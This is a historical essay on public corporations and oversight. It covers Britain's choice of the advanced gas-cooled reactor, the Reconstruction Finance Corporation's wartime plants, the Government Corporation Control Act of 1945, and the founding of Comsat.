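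### The choice of the advanced gas-cooled reactor

By the mid-1960s Britain needed a successor to the Magnox stations. The Authority had developed the advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR), which kept the graphite core but ran hotter and used enriched uranium. Its main rivals were American designs cooled by ordinary water. The buyer was another public corporation, the Central Electricity Generating Board, which recovered its costs from its customers. In 1965 Fred Lee announced that the board would order AGRs. Kay (2002) quotes his remark, "I am quite sure we have hit the jackpot this time," with some bitterness in *Britain counts the cost of wasted energy*.

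The first station, Dungeness B in Kent, was ordered in August 1965. The Authority had tested the design only in a small prototype at Windscale, and each new reactor was to be about twenty times as powerful. The contractor collapsed in 1969 with the station far from complete. Dungeness B first started up in December 1982. By then it had cost more than five times the original estimate, and engineers had cut its planned output by over 20 percent. The electricity boards had ordered several more AGR stations without waiting to see the first one work, and Britain eventually built seven in all.

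The economist David Henderson made the AGR widely known as an example of waste. In a lecture in May 1976, he set out the probable losses from two government-backed projects, the AGR and the supersonic airliner Concorde. Henderson recalls in *The UK* that he said in a later radio talk that these might be two of the three worst civil investment decisions in history, the third being the Soviet counterpart to Concorde.

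Kelsey's *When Missions Fail* (2023) blames the AGR decision on what he calls state technocrats, influential scientists and engineers in the technical parts of government. According to Soft Machines' summary of his account in *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme*, the sceptics worked in separate departments and never put together a case against the reactor. The Authority both developed the AGR and advised the government on reactors, so it was in effect judging its own product. The Lord President's power to give particular directions was designed to stop an Authority that defied ministers, and was of little use when ministers believed the Authority's advice.

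It is harder to blame the loss on the choice of reactor than Henderson's remark suggests. American utilities, including TVA, later suffered huge overruns on water-cooled reactors, so a British order for one might also have gone badly. Some later AGRs also produced electricity for more than forty years. Soft Machines argues that Henderson's article itself did harm by leaving the Treasury with a morbid fear of large projects, which has kept Britain from building useful ones. None of this excuses ordering a whole series before the first station had run. An independent reviewer with access to the Authority's data could have objected to that in 1965, whichever reactor the reviewer preferred.

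### From atomic weapons to fusion

Parliament later broke the Authority up by function. In 1971 it moved the fuel business, including most of Windscale, and the production of medical isotopes into separate companies. The *Atomic Energy Authority (Weapons Group) Act 1973* transferred the weapons group to the secretary of state, returning bomb-making to an ordinary ministry. In 1981 Parliament widened the minister's power to make the Authority sell shares in its companies, even if the sale did not promote atomic energy. The isotope company was sold to private investors in 1982, and much of the Authority's commercial research business followed in 1996.

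The Authority survives as Britain's public fusion research body. It is based at Culham in Oxfordshire, where it ran the Joint European Torus, a large experimental fusion machine, until the end of 2023. The *Atomic Energy Authority Act 1954* was still in force in July 2024, including its section on the minister's powers over the Authority.

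## The case for speed: wartime corporations

Lilienthal and Morrison valued corporations for keeping managers at a distance from politicians, but Jesse Jones, a Houston property developer who dominated the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) from 1933 to 1945, valued them because they could commit money quickly. At the start of 1942 he explained that the war agencies often came to him when they "must act swiftly in order to get production started" and the usual process took too long, according to *Creating New Industries from Scratch*, a page on the advocacy site American System Now. Normally, a department prepared an estimate, waited for Congress to appropriate the money, and then placed contracts under procurement rules. The RFC could pay for a factory first and settle later which department would bear the cost.

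### From bank loans to arms plants

President Herbert Hoover signed the charter of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) on 22 January 1932, intending it to lend to struggling banks and railroads for about two years. The Treasury bought all $500 million of its capital stock, and the RFC could borrow several times that amount by issuing government-guaranteed notes, which the Treasury could buy. Congress therefore capped the RFC's total borrowing but did not vote on each use of the money, and the RFC could relend repayments. Financial History (2022) describes the RFC as a "back door" to the Treasury.

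The RFC also had to obtain "reasonable assurance" that a borrower would repay. A new factory for military aircraft engines offered little such assurance, because the orders could stop at any time. On 25 June 1940, three days after France signed an armistice with Germany, Congress gave the RFC another way to pay for such factories. The title of the U.S. Congress's *To authorize the purchase by the Reconstruction Finance Corporation of stock* (1940) was mainly about home-loan banks, but the law's fifth section let the RFC create corporations that could build arms plants and lease them to private manufacturers. These corporations could also make weapons themselves if the president found it necessary.

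Creating such a corporation required only a request from the Federal Loan Administrator and the president's approval, not a new statute. Jones held that post and, according to PBS's *Brother, Can You Spare A Billion?*, insisted on keeping it when Roosevelt also made him secretary of commerce.

Senator Robert Taft of Ohio warned that any corporation created this way would be "gone forever from the care of Congress" and could go into almost any business. American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories*, a 2026 history of the programme, replies that Taft offered no other way to build the factories. That is a fair answer to his charge of socialism, but it doesn't address his concern that Congress would lose oversight of the corporations.

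By the end of August the RFC had created four subsidiaries, including the Rubber Reserve Company and the Defense Plant Corporation (DPC). The DPC's board had none of the TVA board's independence. White (1949), in *Financing Industrial Expansion for War*, lists its members as the RFC's five directors, Jones, and three RFC officials, including the chief auditor.

### How the lease worked

The government had first planned to lend manufacturers the money. In the summer of 1940 the RFC offered the aircraft company Curtiss-Wright a loan for the full cost of an engine plant in Ohio. The company would repay it only out of the price of engines it sold to the army and navy, and would then keep the plant. Clifford Durr, an RFC lawyer, objected that the company would acquire a factory without risking any money. Curtiss-Wright turned the offer down anyway, partly because a legal cap on its profits made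 the repayments awkward.

Durr thought the government should own the factories it financed. Private companies would lease and run them, since the government had no time to hire its own managers. The government would take the risk that a factory had no peacetime use, and the company would be responsible for running it well.

The car maker Packard signed the first lease in September 1940, for machinery to build 800 Rolls-Royce aircraft engines a month. Britain was to receive two-thirds of them and paid $16 million towards the machinery. The DPC paid the other $8 million and kept title to what it bought. Packard owed $1,500 in rent for each engine it delivered to the American government. At the planned rate, the rent would come to about $400,000 a month and cover the DPC's $8 million in twenty months.

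Packard could include this rent in the price of its engines but could not otherwise charge for the machinery. The armed services therefore still paid for the equipment as they bought each engine, using the money Congress gave them for engines. The DPC supplied the cash before there were any engines to buy.

The lease also let Packard buy all the machinery at the higher of two prices. Both started with the original cost plus 4 percent interest a year. One subtracted 10 percent depreciation a year, and the other subtracted the rent Packard had already paid. After five years, with simple interest, Packard would have to pay at least $5.6 million however much rent it had paid, so a long war would not make the machinery free. In the First World War, by contrast, many contractors had included the cost of new plants in the prices they charged the War Department for supplies, and then kept the plants.

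The DPC also used "take-out agreements" for most of its projects. The department that wanted a plant paid a fixed share of the cost at once and promised the rest if Congress later appropriated it. American Affairs says this could make a department's construction money go two and a half times as far. Congress could in theory refuse to pay, but the factory would usually be built by then. Departments still owed about $2 billion under these agreements at the end of 1945.

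A small staff at the Defense Plant Corporation (DPC) handled the requests. The War Department phoned in its list each morning, the lawyers drafted contracts during the day, and the DPC often released the money within twenty-four hours. It could work this fast because it let the requesting department decide what to build.

### An alumina plant in Arkansas

The plant at Hurricane Creek, Arkansas, shows both the strengths and weaknesses of the system. In 1941 the War Department pressed the civilian planners at the Office of Production Management to work out how much aluminium the aircraft programme would need. They found the country would be at least 600 million pounds short. Until then Alcoa had made all the raw aluminium in the United States, and the planners wanted other companies to get half of the new capacity.

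In June the DPC's staff were ready to sign with one of those companies, Reynolds Metals. Jones stopped them and negotiated in person with Alcoa's chairman. He had to ask the chairman how aluminium was made. After a week he agreed that Alcoa would build all 600 million pounds of smelting capacity, though Reynolds would operate a sixth of it. The DPC would also pay for an alumina plant at Hurricane Creek, which Alcoa would run to supply the smelters with raw material. Alcoa would keep 15 percent of the profits from the government's aluminium plants and pay the rest as rent, and the DPC would cover any losses.

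A Senate committee found that the contract had few safeguards for the government and was much too favourable to Alcoa. The bargaining and the controversy caused months of delay. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December, less than a tenth of the new capacity was ready. Durr had resigned in October, after Jones negotiated another generous deal, this one with Bethlehem Steel.

Production then rose quickly, and public ownership of the plants proved useful after the war. The government ended Alcoa's leases and in 1946 leased Hurricane Creek to Reynolds, which later bought it. Reynolds and the industrialist Henry Kaiser also took over government smelters, and Alcoa finally had large competitors. White notes that the DPC had given no purchase option on about a quarter of its investment, including the smelters, in some cases to keep the government free to choose a buyer. The government would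 have had much less say over who owned the plants if Alcoa had built them with a government loan.

### How much the corporations built

The DPC paid for most of the RFC's factories. Charles Henderson, the RFC's chairman, gives the totals in *Construction Activities of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation* (1946). From 1940 to 1945 the RFC and its subsidiaries authorised $9.8 billion for war facilities, nearly $9 billion of it through the DPC. They built or equipped more than 2,000 industrial plants and 62 flying schools. The RFC's actual investment was smaller, about $6.8 billion in mid-1945. By the end of the war the DPC owned about 10 to 12 percent of the country's industrial capacity, including almost all of its synthetic rubber and magnesium plants.

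American Affairs credits the DPC with about two-thirds of the new industrial capacity of the war years, which seems too high. White attributes two-thirds to all government agencies together, and Charles Henderson attributes about half of the federal total to the RFC. By those figures, the RFC and its subsidiaries paid for roughly a third of the new capacity.

Ordinary departments built the other federal half, which is a problem for Jones's argument. The Army Corps of Engineers, for instance, built the uranium works at Oak Ridge without a corporation. The RFC's own pace also depended heavily on whether the country was at war. It and its subsidiaries authorised about $2.1 billion of facilities up to the end of 1941, and twice as much in the first six months after Pearl Harbor, from January to June 1942, with much the same powers.

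The corporate form made more difference in 1940 and 1941, when Congress had voted little money for factories and companies doubted there would be a war. In June 1940 the War Department received $200 million for new facilities and needed all of it for arsenals. Under an alternative contract, private banks would lend the money for a plant and the government would repay them over five years, but this arrangement eventually covered only $342 million of facilities.

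A corporation could also speed up production by promising to buy equipment. From late 1940 the DPC guaranteed to buy machine tools that nobody had yet ordered, so that manufacturers could start work early. As factories bought the tools, the DPC cancelled its orders. Charles Henderson reports that the RFC made about $1.9 billion of these commitments and had to keep less than $3 million worth of tools. A department with only one year's appropriation could hardly have promised as much.

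The auditors who examined the DPC after the war complained of "excessive disregard of cost". The corporation had not received regular reports on what its tenants produced, and it never worked out exactly how much it had invested in each plant. When the tenants returned the factories, it could not be sure that it had got back everything it had paid for.

### Synthetic rubber

Before the war, the United States imported nearly all its rubber from South-East Asia. The most promising substitute, Buna S, was a German invention. Standard Oil of New Jersey held the American patents through agreements with the German chemical company I. G. Farben.

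In 1940, government planners recommended building capacity for 100,000 tons of synthetic rubber a year. Jones thought this unnecessary, according to *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo 1959), a study for the Senate. He asked the companies what they could do for about $30 million, which reduced the plan to 40,000 tons. Early in 1941 he suspended that plan, then proposed four small plants with a combined capacity of 2,500 tons a year. He returned to the 40,000-ton plan in May, under pressure from the production planners. In December, when Japan was about to seize the rubber plantations, work had not begun on any of the plants for making butadiene, the main ingredient.

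The target then rose to 400,000 tons within weeks, and later to about twice that. The Rubber Reserve Company supervised the programme, the DPC paid for the plants, and rubber, oil and chemical companies ran them for a fee. Output of the main tyre rubber, according to the chemistry education site PSLC, was as follows:

| Year | Tons |
|---|---|
| 1942 | 3,721 |
| 1943 | 182,259 |
| 1944 | 670,268 |
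| 1945 | 756,042 |

The 1943 figure was less than half of what Rubber Reserve had promised. Solo blames poor planning. The RFC employed bankers and lawyers and had almost no engineers, so it relied on the companies to choose the processes. Most of them wanted to make butadiene from petroleum, which required materials and equipment also needed for aviation fuel. Plants that made it from alcohol were simpler and supplied about four-fifths of the butadiene in 1943. Jones told a presidential committee in 1942 that he had not known butadiene could be made from alcohol.

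That committee, under the financier Bernard Baruch, recommended a rubber director with authority over the whole programme, and Roosevelt appointed one in September 1942. But Rubber Reserve kept supervising construction, and the new director inherited its contracts. TIME's *Rubber Toward a Triumph* observed that the first 250,000 tons of annual capacity predated the Baruch report.

Government ownership helped because no company wanted to risk its own money on a product that might be worthless once natural rubber returned. But a department with enough money could also have owned the plants, and the RFC had had the power to build them for eighteen months before Pearl Harbor without doing so. The companies also had to share what they knew, and TIME reported in 1942 that they had pooled their patents in Rubber Reserve on 19 December 1941, after prodding from the Justice Department. War demand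 and the pooled patents explain most of the growth in output. The corporation made it easier to pay for plants once Jones had decided to build them.

Canada used the corporate form differently. Its Polymer Corporation at Sarnia, Ontario, was a state company with its own board, and by 1951 it ran all its plants with its own staff. It invested in research, sold speciality rubbers abroad and paid dividends to the Canadian treasury. Solo thought part of the American industry could have followed this model.

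### Far from Congress, close to the president

The RFC kept creating subsidiaries during the war, and Congress debated few of them beforehand. The Petroleum Reserves Corporation of 1943 tried to buy an American oil company's concession in Saudi Arabia, a foreign policy venture that Congress had never specifically approved. The Cato Institute puts the RFC's financing of eight wartime subsidiaries at more than $21 billion. Unease about these corporations led to the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945.

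The president had far more control. Each new corporation needed his approval, and under his wartime powers he could move one from one agency to another by executive order. In 1942 he gave the Board of Economic Warfare, under Vice President Henry Wallace, authority to tell the RFC's subsidiaries which materials to buy abroad. Jones still controlled the money, and the two men fought over it for more than a year. In June 1943 Wallace publicly accused Jones of delaying purchases needed for the war, which Jones denied. In July Roosevelt abolished Wallace's board and moved the RFC's foreign purchasing subsidiaries to a new office under Leo Crowley, without a vote by Congress or the subsidiaries' directors.

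Jones himself was harder to remove because conservatives in Congress trusted him and Roosevelt needed their support, although nothing in the RFC's charter protected him. In January 1945, after winning a fourth term, Roosevelt finally asked for Jones's resignation and nominated Wallace as secretary of commerce. The Senate confirmed Wallace only after Congress had passed a law taking the RFC out of the Commerce Department.

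### The sale of the plants and the end of the RFC

Building quickly in 1942 also limited the government's choices when it sold the factories. U.S. Steel had built and run the DPC's largest project, a steelworks at Geneva, Utah, that cost about $200 million. In 1946 it bought the works for $47.5 million. The low price doesn't prove favouritism, because a war plant was worth less in peacetime and few other companies could have run one that size, but the sale did make the country's largest steelmaker larger at public expense.

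The government owned the synthetic rubber plants until 1955, and by then the companies that ran them had a long-standing advantage over other buyers. They knew the processes, employed the trained staff and had been free to install improvements on which they held new patents. Each of the plants that made tyre rubber, except one, attracted a single bid, from the company or companies already running it. The butadiene plants attracted some competition, but previous operators were among the buyers of all but one.

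The RFC continued lending to private business after the war, when there was no longer an emergency to justify quick decisions with little scrutiny. In 1950 and 1951 a Senate subcommittee under J. William Fulbright found that political influence had affected its loans, and criticised a White House aide, Donald Dawson, for his influence over RFC directors. The public remembered the mink coat that a lawyer for borrowers had helped a White House stenographer get. Her husband had once worked for the RFC. President Truman replaced the board with a single administrator in 1951. Notes in the U.S. Code (2005) record that Congress ended the RFC's lending powers in 1953 and that a reorganisation plan abolished it on 30 June 1957.

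## The case for control: the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945

In 1940 Senator Taft warned that Congress would lose control of any corporation the RFC created. Five years later Congress passed the Government Corporation Control Act, which put the RFC's wartime subsidiaries, the TVA and most other federal corporations under common budget and audit rules. The argument for the Act is that voters can't vote out a corporation's directors, only the president and members of Congress. If those politicians can't see the corporation's accounts or change its plans, a voter who thinks it has wasted money or flooded a valley it shouldn't have has no way to hold anyone responsible.

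### The Brownlow Committee

Roosevelt heard the case for control from a committee he had appointed, led by Louis Brownlow, an expert on city government. The *Report of the President's Committee on Administrative Management*, published in January 1937, counted more than 100 separate bodies that were supposed to report to the president, and compared them to the barns and sheds of an old farm, put up without a plan. It proposed placing all of them, corporations included, inside twelve departments.

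The President's Committee on Administrative Management criticized the independent regulatory commissions most harshly, calling them a headless "fourth branch" of government. It said they had "power without responsibility", while the president had "responsibility without power", because the public blamed him for decisions he did not control. The same reasoning applies to government corporations, but less closely, because people must obey a regulator's orders, whereas a corporation's customers can sometimes buy elsewhere, though most households on TVA's lines could not.

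The committee proposed tighter control of corporations rather than abolition. Dimock (1949), in *Government Corporations; A Focus of Policy and Administration, II*, summarises the plan. Each corporation would keep its board but come under a supervisory agency in a department. The head of that agency, who answered to the president, would appoint the government's directors. The president could also impose civil-service rules and central controls on budgeting, accounting, audit and borrowing.

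Congress rejected the committee's reorganisation bill, reluctant to give up its own influence over agencies and jobs, and passed a weaker law in 1939.

### The Comptroller General and the TVA

Congress already had an official who claimed the right to check corporations. John McCarl, the Comptroller General from 1921 to 1936, read spending laws strictly, and his staff at GAO went through a department's payments one by one. If they thought the law did not permit a payment, they could "disallow" it and hold the official who made it personally liable.

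A corporation looked like a way to spend money outside Comptroller General McCarl's control. In 1933 the administration set up a company under a state charter to build low-cost housing, with perpetual existence and no limit on its borrowing. *Agencies of the Recovery Program*, a law article of the time, raised the question of whether such a charter exempted the company's spending from his authority. McCarl settled the question in January 1934 by refusing to sign the warrant for the company's money, which in effect ended the company.

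TVA was harder to stop, because Congress had given it its own charter. GAO and TVA argued for years over whether GAO could disallow TVA's payments or only report on them. If GAO could disallow them, a manager who bought a turbine quickly might learn much later that he had used the wrong procedure and owed the money himself. But if GAO could only report, TVA's board would judge its own spending.

TVA won most of its argument with GAO. Under the U.S. Code, the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, must let TVA answer his criticisms before he reports them. In November 1941 Congress also barred GAO from disallowing any expenditure that TVA's board had found necessary to carry out its Act. In 1979 Cam Industries complained that TVA was about to give a contract to a rival whose bid did not meet the terms. In *Cam Industries, Inc* (1979), GAO declined to consider the protest because it could not disallow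 the payment and so had no remedy to offer.

### Senator Byrd's inquiry

Harry Byrd, a Virginia Democrat, took an interest in government corporations while looking for spending to cut. He chaired a joint committee that Congress created in 1941 to study all federal expenditure and recommend ending any it judged nonessential, according to the Congressional Research Service. Corporations were a difficult target because one like the RFC could spend heavily in a year when it appeared in no appropriation bill. Byrd's committee published a separate report on corporations in 1944, and the next year he and Senator Hugh Butler, a Nebraska Republican, introduced a bill to control them.

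Pritchett (1946), in *The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945*, cites a census of about 115 federal corporate agencies with assets of over $20 billion. More than half were regional farm-credit and home-loan bodies, which came in sets of twelve, so the count overstates how widely the government used the corporate form.

Brownlow had wanted a stronger president, while Byrd, who distrusted Roosevelt's spending, wanted a stronger Congress. Both goals required regular budgets and audits, so a coalition was possible. In February 1945, in the same law that took the RFC away from the Commerce Department, Congress ordered GAO to audit all government corporations. A House committee then held eight days of hearings on a fuller bill, recorded in *To provide for Financial Control of Government Corporations* (1945). Truman signed the final version on 6 December.

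### How the Act works

*An Act To provide for financial control of Government corporations* (1945) lists the corporations it covers without defining the term. The list of wholly owned corporations has 41 entries, some of which cover a whole group of regional bodies. They include the RFC, the Defense Plant Corporation, TVA and the United States Spruce Production Corporation, which had supplied timber for aircraft in the First World War. The list also includes Fannie Mae, because the government then owned all of it. A much shorter list of mixed-ownership corporations contains the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the Federal Land Banks, the Federal Home Loan Banks and the banks for cooperatives.

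Each wholly owned corporation had to send a yearly budget to the president's Bureau of the Budget by 15 September. Congress called for a "business-type budget", meaning a plan of operations with forecasts of income, expenses, borrowing and the corporation's financial condition, and with room for emergencies. Unlike an ordinary department's budget, which divides a fixed sum among approved purposes, a corporation's budget could allow for sales that rose or fell during the year. The president could change the plan before sending it to Congress, which would pass legislation on it "if necessary".

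Those two words left corporations considerable freedom. The same section let them keep financing whatever existing law authorised and make contracts that ran beyond the fiscal year. It also preserved TVA's right to reinvest its power revenue. A corporation with its own income could therefore keep operating if Congress did nothing.

The Act required GAO to audit wholly owned and mixed-ownership corporations every year by commercial methods, at the offices where they kept their books. GAO's auditors could see every record, and the corporations paid for their work. By the following January, the Comptroller General had to send Congress a report identifying any spending he considered unlawful. In most cases he could no longer block such spending, as McCarl had, but could only report it publicly. The Act also left TVA's 1941 protection in place.

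The Act required the Treasury secretary to approve the interest rate, maturity, price and timing of any bonds a corporation sold to the public. Corporations had to keep their bank accounts, apart from small balances, with the Treasury or a bank it approved, and they needed Treasury permission to trade in more than $100,000 of federal securities. The secretary had no say over what a corporation built with borrowed money, but he could delay a project by refusing to approve the timing or price of its bonds. The farm-credit bodies only had to consult him, and he could report any disagreement to Congress.

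Mixed-ownership corporations did not have to submit budgets. Once a corporation had repaid all the government's capital, it was also exempt from the annual audit and most of the Treasury's controls. This gave private owners a reason to buy the government out.

The last part of the Act barred officials, agencies and existing corporations from setting up or acquiring another corporation to act for the government unless an act of Congress specifically authorised it. This closed the route McCarl had blocked in 1934. It might not have stopped the Defense Plant Corporation, since the 1940 law had expressly let the RFC create subsidiaries. Corporations with state charters had to close by the end of June 1948 or obtain a federal charter. The Commodity Credit Corporation, which supports farm prices, had operated under a Delaware charter since 1933 and received its federal one on 29 June 1948.

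Congress also provided for stricter control. The Bureau of the Budget could recommend, with the president's approval, that a corporation follow the same financial rules as an ordinary agency. If Congress agreed, the corporation would keep its legal identity but lose its business-type budget.

### The objection from autonomy

Truman said in his signing statement, published by the Truman Library (1945), that the Act increased control over corporations "without impairing their usefulness". Advocates of autonomy doubted that it could do both. They thought there was little point in creating a corporation if its managers, like those of a department, had to defend next year's plans before budget officials and congressional committees.

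Dimock defended managers' freedom but accepted that they must answer to both Congress and the president. In the first half of his article, *Government Corporations; a Focus of Policy and Administration, I* (1949), he concluded that the new central controls had inevitably reduced managers' authority and initiative. But he thought managers felt this more in borrowing and new investment than in budgeting and audits. That weakens the objection to annual budgets, the part of the Act that most resembled departmental control.

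The objection is stronger against the reformers' next proposal. In 1949 a commission under former president Herbert Hoover recommended that corporations make major additions to their plant only with prior approval and an appropriation from Congress. The TVA would then have had to request each new power station much as a department requests a building, with the delay that the corporate form is meant to avoid.

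Congress seldom changed the budgets it received under the 1945 Act. According to the Congressional Research Service, many members felt uneasy with such broad plans. The public-administration scholar Harold Seidman described the review as qualitative rather than quantitative, meaning that legislators could ask whether a programme made sense but did not fix each sum. Managers could accept this kind of review, but it gave Congress less control than "annual scrutiny" suggests.

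### Truman's criteria applied

In 1948, Truman set out criteria, which the Act lacked, for deciding when a government corporation was suitable. The work should be mainly commercial, bring in revenue that could cover its costs, and involve frequent dealings with the public. He added that a corporation is useful because it can deal with people as a private firm would in similar work.

TVA's power programme passes the test because it sells a product that private companies also sell, its prices can cover its costs, and it deals constantly with suppliers and customers. Its flood control work does not, because TVA doesn't charge the people downstream for protecting them.

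Congress has treated Truman's criteria for government corporations as advice. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, which Congress created in 2004 to give grants to developing countries, does not meet them. It sells nothing and nobody expects it to support itself, so the Congressional Research Service (2006) left it off its own list of government corporations. Congress nevertheless called it one and added it to the list in the 1945 Act. The Congressional Research Service also judged that the Patent and Trademark Office and the Mint met the basic criteria, although neither was a corporation.

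### Exemptions and disputed counts

The Act lists the corporations it covers by name, so it weakens whenever Congress creates a corporation and leaves it off the list. GAO reported in *Congress Should Consider Revising Basic Corporate Control Laws* that 23 corporations, about half of those in existence, fell outside the Act's accountability rules by 1983. The Postal Service has stayed off the list since Congress made it a corporate body in 1970.

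Control also loosened for the corporations on the list. In 1975, at GAO's request, Congress let it audit them once every three years instead of annually. Annual audits returned in 1990, but inspectors general and outside firms could also do them. The Bureau of the Budget once had a special office to oversee corporations and advise on new ones. According to the Congressional Research Service, that office declined in the 1960s, and by some point in the 1970s little of its expertise remained. The Bureau's successor, the Office of Management and Budget, assigns each corporation to the staff who handle its policy area. Congress also divides oversight among its committees by policy area. A committee that likes a corporation's programme has little reason to insist on general rules for all corporations.

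The ban on unauthorised corporations has lasted better. In 1998 GAO's lawyers concluded that the Federal Communications Commission had broken it by having two corporations set up to run subsidies for schools and rural health care, and the commission later merged them into an existing company. But the rule in the U.S. Code covers only corporations meant "to act as an agency", so people can dispute whether it applies. In 1996 the Office of Personnel Management turned its background-investigations branch into an employee-owned company, and people disputed its status.

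The number of government corporations is also uncertain. GAO's *Government Operations* (1988) profiled 45, more than twice as many as GAO counted in 1995.

| Year | Source | Number | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Pritchett | about 115 | All federal corporate agencies, including each regional bank |
| 1988 | GAO | 45 | Corporations Congress had created or authorised |
| 1995 | GAO | 22 | Bodies that described themselves as government corporations |
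| 2006 | Congressional Research Service | 18 | Agencies selling a service and meant roughly to cover their costs |
| 2011 | Congressional Research Service | 17 | The same |

Some of the fall occurred because the government closed most of the wartime corporations within a few years. Much of the rest comes from narrower definitions. The 2011 figure is also out of date because Congress has since abolished the Valles Caldera Trust, which ran a ranch in New Mexico, and replaced the Overseas Private Investment Corporation with a larger development bank.

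In 1983, GAO proposed a general definition of government corporations with common standards of accountability. The Congressional Research Service describes two opposing schools of thought. One would go further than GAO and enact a national incorporation law with criteria that every proposed corporation must meet. The other would give corporations as much autonomy as possible and leave their duties to their individual charters. Congress has mostly followed the second approach. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, it was still naming corporations individually when it revised the Act's list in 2018 and December 2020.

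## The case for shared ownership: Comsat

The 1945 Act dealt mainly with corporations that the government owned, but Congress designed the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, to provide a public service with no government shareholding. Private investors would supply the money and elect most of the board, and the president would appoint the rest. Supporters hoped private capital would get satellites into service quickly and a divided board would stop any one company from running them for its own benefit.

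### Who should own the satellites

In 1961 American telephone calls to Europe went by undersea cable or radio. According to Levin (1965), in *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites*, a single satellite in a fixed position over the Atlantic could provide as many circuits as the whole world then had for such calls. With so much spare capacity, a second system would have few customers, and forecasters did not expect even the first to break even before 1970. Congress was therefore choosing the owner of a probable monopoly. It was also in a hurry, because it did not want the Soviet Union to build a satellite system first.

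The telephone and telegraph companies, known in law as common carriers, wanted to own the satellite system. AT&T, the largest, handled almost all overseas calls and had built Telstar, an experimental satellite that NASA launched for it in July 1962. Senator Robert Kerr of Oklahoma supported them. The carriers had engineers and customers, and they could spread the early losses over domestic as well as overseas calls. But AT&T owned undersea cables, which satellites might make worthless, and a manufacturing subsidiary that would want the equipment contracts. Some sixty companies hoped to sell equipment to the system.

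Senator Estes Kefauver, whose home state, Tennessee, was the heart of TVA's territory, wanted the government to own the satellites. Taxpayers had already paid for the rockets and much of the research. In *Leonard Marks*, an interview from the COMSAT History Project, a founding director of the company recalls that the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the technology and handed it over at no cost. A public owner would have no cable business to protect and could serve poor countries at a loss. Levin compares the idea to a public highway that private trucking companies use.

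Opponents feared that the government would use the satellites to expand into the rest of the telephone business. They also said that a private company would recruit engineers faster. Levin notes that this claim remained in dispute to the end, since the government also had the expertise and was the only body that could launch satellites.

Nicholas Katzenbach of the Justice Department worked out a compromise that let carriers, equipment makers and the public all buy shares. Lee Loevinger, who then headed the department's antitrust division, claimed some of the credit in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Lee Loevinger* (1985). He remembered suggesting, when the Senate was close to deadlock, that the president should appoint some of the directors but not all. He was speaking more than twenty years later, and warned that people mistake such snapshots for full recollection. Congress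 also considered a company that would exclude every carrier and manufacturer, which would have competed hardest with the cables but taken longest to start.

### The filibuster

Kefauver and a small group of liberal Democrats tried to defeat the bill with a filibuster. The U.S. Senate's *Turning Point* counts ten of them, including Wayne Morse of Oregon, who had once held the record for the longest filibuster by one senator. Debate began in mid-June 1962 and continued on and off into August. Liberals had long condemned the filibuster because southern senators used it against civil rights bills.

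Mike Mansfield, the majority leader, moved for cloture, a vote to end debate that needed the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. Time's *The Congress* reports that he asked whether the Senate would "continue to dawdle" while two Soviet cosmonauts were in orbit. On 14 August he won by 63 votes to 27, three more than he needed. It was the first successful cloture vote since 1927.

The Senate then rejected government ownership by a wide margin. Voteview's *Key Vote 87th Congress > Senate > Vote 327* records a 73 to 13 vote to set aside Morse's amendment for a public satellite authority. The Senate set aside Kefauver's alternative the next day and passed the bill 66 to 11 on 17 August. President John F. Kennedy signed it at the end of the month.

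### The charter

The charter, the U.S. Congress's *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*, authorised a for-profit corporation that "will not be an agency or establishment" of the government. It reserved half the shares for carriers approved by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, and capped their combined holding at 50 percent. Anyone could buy the rest, up to 10 percent of the voting stock each, a limit that did not apply to individual carriers.

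Comsat's board had fifteen members. Each year the carriers elected six and the other shareholders elected six. The president appointed the remaining three to staggered three-year terms, with the Senate's consent. No carrier could vote for more than three candidates, which kept AT&T from filling all the carriers' seats.

Congress divided supervision among several bodies. The president reviewed the company's work, coordinated the agencies that dealt with it and supervised its relations with foreign governments. NASA launched the satellites at the company's expense and advised on their design. The FCC had the most detailed powers. It regulated rates, approved the satellites' technical characteristics, authorised borrowing and later share issues, and could forbid or order additions to the system. It also had to ensure that equipment makers could compete for contracts. If Comsat departed from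 the purposes of the Act, the attorney general could ask a court to stop it. Levin saw a gap in this scheme, because NASA only advised the FCC and might have to launch a system it had advised against.

The president's control was greatest at the start. Kennedy chose the entire founding board in October 1962, and the company needed his approval for its articles of incorporation. These directors ran Comsat until the first shareholders' meeting in September 1964, when the public shareholders elected six of them to the permanent board.

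### Three votes in fifteen

With all fifteen directors voting, a proposal needed eight votes. The president's three directors could neither pass nor block a proposal alone. If all three supported it, it needed five votes from the twelve elected directors, and if all three opposed it, it needed eight. They could therefore decide any question that divided the carriers' six directors from the public shareholders' six, so Schrader (1965), in *The Communications Satellite Corporation*, expected them to hold the balance of power.

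Both groups of shareholders wanted dividends, and the twelve directors they elected could outvote the three appointed by the president of the United States. They could pass a plan that raised profits but harmed callers or American foreign policy. AT&T alone elected three directors, as many as the president appointed. The Act gave the presidential directors no veto and no right to refer a dispute to the White House. The government held no shares, so it could not vote at shareholders' meetings. The whole board chose the company's president and could dismiss him.

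The three did not clearly represent the president either. The attorney general advised in 1962 that their offices would be private, not public. Schrader also found some indication in the congressional debates that their duty was to the company. Presidents chose prominent people from business, labour and education rather than officials responsible for communications. President Lyndon Johnson's first choices included Frederic Donner, the chairman of General Motors. The White House (1975) announced the nominations of Donner, for another term, and George Meany, the president of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. In 1980 Jimmy Carter chose another officer of the federation to replace Meany.

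The FCC could do more than the presidential directors, although it had no seat on the board. In July 1963 it approved a $600,000 bank loan to Comsat but restricted $500,000 of it to research and design. It also criticised the directors for failing to put the shares on sale. Comsat complained that the commission was taking over the directors' job. The presidential directors could tell the government what was happening inside the company and occasionally decide a split vote, but the power to compel the company lay almost entirely with the regulators.

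Schrader thought that so much outside supervision might lead a court to treat Comsat as part of the government. But under the test the U.S. Supreme Court later set in *Lebron*, Comsat was private because the president appointed only three of its fifteen directors.

### The first commercial satellite

In June 1964 Comsat raised $200 million by selling ten million shares at $20 each. AT&T bought 29 percent for about $58 million, and the telegraph and telephone company ITT bought 10.5 percent. Comsat therefore started with money its shareholders could lose, rather than by borrowing on an implicit government guarantee as Fannie Mae did.

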